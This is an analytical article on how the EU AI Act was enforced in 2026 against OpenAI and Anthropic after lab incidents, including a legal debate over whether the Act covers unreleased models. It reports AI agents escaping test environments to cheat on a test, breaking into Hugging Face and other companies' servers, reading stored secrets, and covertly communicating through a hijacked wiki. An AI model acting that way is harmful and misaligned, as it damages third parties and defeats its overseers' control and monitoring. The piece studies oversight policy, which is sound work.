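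OpenAI then offered the Commission access to its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company wanted to help Europe's institutions and utilities defend themselves. The offer made OpenAI look more cooperative than Anthropic. Regnier said the same outcome would be ideal in the talks with Anthropic, and that once the new powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

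Anthropic had offered ENISA access by June, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 10 September ENISA was testing a later Anthropic model, Mythos 5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The approaching deadline may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, since refusing would soon have risked a fine. But the company made its offer before anyone could compel it to, and it was also under political pressure. ENISA's tests are probably not an evaluation under the AI Act. Only the Commission can order such an evaluation, which would examine whether the provider had met its duties, whereas ENISA is mainly concerned with the threat to European networks.

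### The July incidents

In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. One was Sol, the company's flagship. Stan reports that the models did it to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model was mainly responsible. The company had never placed that model on the market, which later became central to the legal argument.

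According to The Next Web's summary of the report, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, but staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others.

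At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that Meta's models were also involved in hacking incidents.

Brando Benifei complained at the time that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. But on 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately before going public, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both accounts could be true if the Commission knew and the Parliament didn't, in which case Benifei's complaint was about how the EU's institutions share information with each other. The officials did not say how long before publication the companies had told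 them, and a day's notice would be of little use.

### The first information requests

Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to fine a company just for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Cornelißen adds that it can also fine a company for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer. Detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine followed on 10 August. These include how the Commission selects independent experts and how a company can see the file against it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

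The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who wrote it, is a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which he thought understated what the Office was asking for. The Office asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler writes that the Office's supervision had been very cooperative until then.

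Borak reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Regnier said the requests had two strands, one on safety and security and the other mostly on copyright and transparency.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies in the news, may not have been among the first recipients. In mid-September the Commission still had not said whether either had received a request. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, writes that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. That would be a sensible way for a regulator to learn about unfamiliar companies, but it also meant that the two with the most to explain might still be answering informally.

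The Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. These channels may prove as important as the requests, because an employee or customer can report something that the provider would rather leave out.

### The report on the German wiki

Over two months in the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages there to communicate with each other. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Two days later, the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). Regnier would not say when the Commission received it.

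The filing date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company confirmed it. If the five-day deadline applied and the leadership had known for even two weeks, a report filed in early September was late, but one filed in August may have been on time.

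It's also possible that OpenAI had no legal duty to file its report, the first publicly known incident report of the new enforcement period. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm, so the takeover may not count as a serious incident. Nobody outside the company and the Commission knows which obligation the report was meant to satisfy.

Regnier said the Commission expects such a report to be "not just a tick-box" and the provider to be precise about the measures it intends to take. This goes a little further than disclosure, because the regulator can later check the measures a company has named.

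On 11 September researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, in May. Regnier said the same day that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. He declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. This was unfortunate for the public, because the duties that apply to a model depend largely on whether it is on the EU market.

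### Formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary of the article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent information requests.

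Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. She did not name the companies. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

On 9 October, Virkkunen had described the requests to the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, the panel was holding a special meeting about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI systems that improve themselves. Euronews reported that the experts were worried about weak security at leading developers and thought many incidents might be going unreported.

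In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Uuk, citing the news site Rapporteur, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

These are good questions, but four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the regulator was still asking how many incidents there had been.

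### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

Most of the Act's duties for models depend on when a company places a model on the market. Article 2(8), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, exempts research, testing and development before then, except testing in real-world conditions. Yet Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would mean little if this duty covered nothing a company did before release.

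The two provisions work together well enough when the company later releases the model. If a company tests a model in March and releases it in June, then from June it must answer for how it managed risks throughout the process, including during the March tests. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that the Code of Practice also expects signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But if the model escapes in March and the company then decides never to release it, the duties may never take effect.

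On OpenAI's account, that is roughly what happened with its research model.

#### The argument that the Act does not apply

Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an escaped agent into service.

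The Act's recitals explain its articles. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*, the duties apply once a model is on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for research, development and prototyping before then.

#### The argument that it does

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews the opposite view. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The break-in affected Hugging Face's customers in the EU. Euronews reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

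That comparison is a good reason to have such a rule, but a weaker reason to think the Act already contains one. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on what the company was doing and whether it had released the model. It does not mention the effects of an experiment that goes wrong.

The exception for testing in real-world conditions might help the Commission, because the agents were attacking live servers. But the phrase most naturally describes a company that chooses to test its product outside the laboratory, and OpenAI thought it was running a closed test.

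Recital 97 also states that systemic-risk models should "always be subject" to the relevant obligations. This sentence directly follows an exception for models that a company uses only in certain internal processes, and the European Commission has itself treated it as a limit on that exception. Read alone, the sentence seems to settle the matter in the Commission's favour, but in context it is much less clear that it also overrides the exemption for research, and a recital cannot override an article in any case.

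Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers another way to apply the Act to models before their release. Companies often use a model internally for months first, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for six months. Once a company builds a model into a tool that its staff in the EU use, it has arguably put that tool into service, and under Recital 97 the model then counts as being on the market. Otherwise the Act would cover a company's weaker internal tools but not the powerful general-purpose models that could do the most damage.

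Models made and used solely for scientific research are also exempt. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, and suggests borrowing a test from the EU's chemicals law, which treats an activity as scientific research if it happens on a small scale under controlled conditions. A company studying how a small, deliberately flawed model behaves would probably qualify, but one using a powerful model to improve its next product would not.

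But even Pistillo concludes that the Act applies only once a model has been deployed, inside or outside the company. If OpenAI had only tested the research model, this argument fails. If its European staff were also using the model for their work, it could succeed. The phrase "internal research model" could describe either case.

#### Other ways to reach the same incident

The Commission may do better to concentrate on Sol. If OpenAI had placed Sol on the EU market by the time of the test, the exemption for activity before release does not cover Sol, and Article 55 applied in full. OpenAI could reply that Sol played the smaller part, but Article 55 has no exception for a model that only helps.

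OpenAI's own security may be another route to enforcement. The agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. The Act requires providers to protect their released systemic-risk models and the infrastructure those models run on. If any of the systems the agents entered also served a released model, the break-in is evidence about the security of a model that the Act clearly covers.

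On the text alone, OpenAI has the better argument about the research model. The arguments about Sol and shared infrastructure are narrower but better supported, and both depend on facts that the Commission can request. The Commission does not need to settle the exemption first, because OpenAI must also manage the risks of models it has released.

The timing could also make enforcement harder, because the break-in happened in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. A failure that continued after 2 August, such as a test environment that was still insecure, would be easier to punish than the break-in itself. For Anthropic's incidents, much depends on whether the Claude models involved were already on the market.

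None of this solves the problem for the next model that escapes before release, the stage at which companies usually run their most demanding tests. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how providers should report such incidents, through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate system, and notes that independent investigators of aviation accidents also cover test flights. Until something similar exists for AI, the regulator may have to rely on companies to report these incidents voluntarily.

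### Forty people and many critics

In June, Virkkunen told the Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people at the end of July, and the New York Times reported in September that the safety unit had about 40. By any of these figures, the unit had little more than one person for each company that received an information request, although many of those companies probably have no systemic-risk model.

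The 60 members of the Scientific Panel add expertise, but most are academics with other jobs. Politico reported in April that officials in the AI Office thought it was understaffed and lacked the authority within the Commission to handle a major crisis.

Axel Voss, who had rejected the three governments' plan in 2023, became one of the most prominent critics. He said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). His criticism is harder for the Commission to dismiss because he belongs to the same party as its president, Ursula von der Leyen. Benifei was more concerned that the Office lacked the means to use its existing powers.

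The open letter that called for checks on providers' own declarations also said the Commission should follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. The Future Society and two other groups, joined by two MEPs and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, sent it in November to the European Council, which brings together the heads of the EU's governments.

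The Commission has publicly answered such criticism by saying that enforcement is under way. Regnier said in September that "the AI Act is fully enforced", and Virkkunen has promised to keep enforcing it and to take "all necessary steps". Regnier's claim is too strong, because although the duties for general-purpose models have been fully enforceable since August, that does not mean the Commission has used all its powers.

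Four months is not long for a regulator that must gather evidence and hear the company before imposing a fine. California's attorney general moved faster but relied on older laws.

Caution about evidence doesn't fully explain the lack of penalties. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab counted 20 missing summaries of training content. Officials can confirm that a public document is missing without examining a model or relying on a theory about escaped agents, yet the Commission has announced no penalty for that either. It may be trying persuasion first. More summaries have since appeared, and one strand of the August requests dealt with transparency. The New York Times offered a different explanation, reporting that fears about Europe's competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement.

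### What would disclosure alone have produced?

Nearly everything the Commission is known to have obtained so far is information. The table shows how it got each item and whether a law requiring only disclosure would have been enough.

| What the Commission or ENISA obtained | How it came about | Would a disclosure law have produced it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's offer of GPT-5.5 Cyber | OpenAI volunteered it | Yes, and so might no law at all |
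| Private briefings on the July incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic briefed officials before going public | Probably |
| OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face | OpenAI published it | Probably |
| OpenAI's report on the German wiki | OpenAI filed it, perhaps because of Article 55 | Yes, if the law required incident reports |
| Any answers to the information requests | The Commission asked, and can fine a company that refuses | Yes, if the regulator could demand documents and punish a refusal |
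| ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra | Apparently by agreement, after the Commission gained the power to demand access | Less likely |

The answers depend heavily on the kind of disclosure law. The three governments' 2023 plan would probably have produced only the first three items, which the companies volunteered. A stricter law, with compulsory incident reports and fines for false answers, could also have produced the next two. Reporting incidents and answering questions truthfully are transparency duties, even though the Act combines them with duties to reduce risk.

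ENISA's access is the clearest candidate for an effect beyond disclosure. A company can satisfy a disclosure law with documents, but a tester with access to the model can find problems the company never wrote down. However, Anthropic made its first offer of access before August, so the power to compel access can only partly explain why ENISA has it.

The duties to act on risk also mean that a company's answers to the Commission can be used against it. Suppose OpenAI tells the Commission that its test environments are still too weak to contain its latest model. Under a law that required only honest disclosure, the company would have complied. Under Article 55, the same answer could be evidence of a breach if the Act covers the model, and the Commission could fine the company or restrict the model. So far no public case has reached that point.

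The prospect of enforcement may still have led companies to improve their security before anyone ordered them to. The Commission's November question about changed practices is the most direct attempt yet to find out. Even a complete answer would not establish whether European law caused any changes OpenAI made, such as rebuilding its test environments, because the company was also facing American subpoenas, a lawsuit from California and pressure from Hugging Face.
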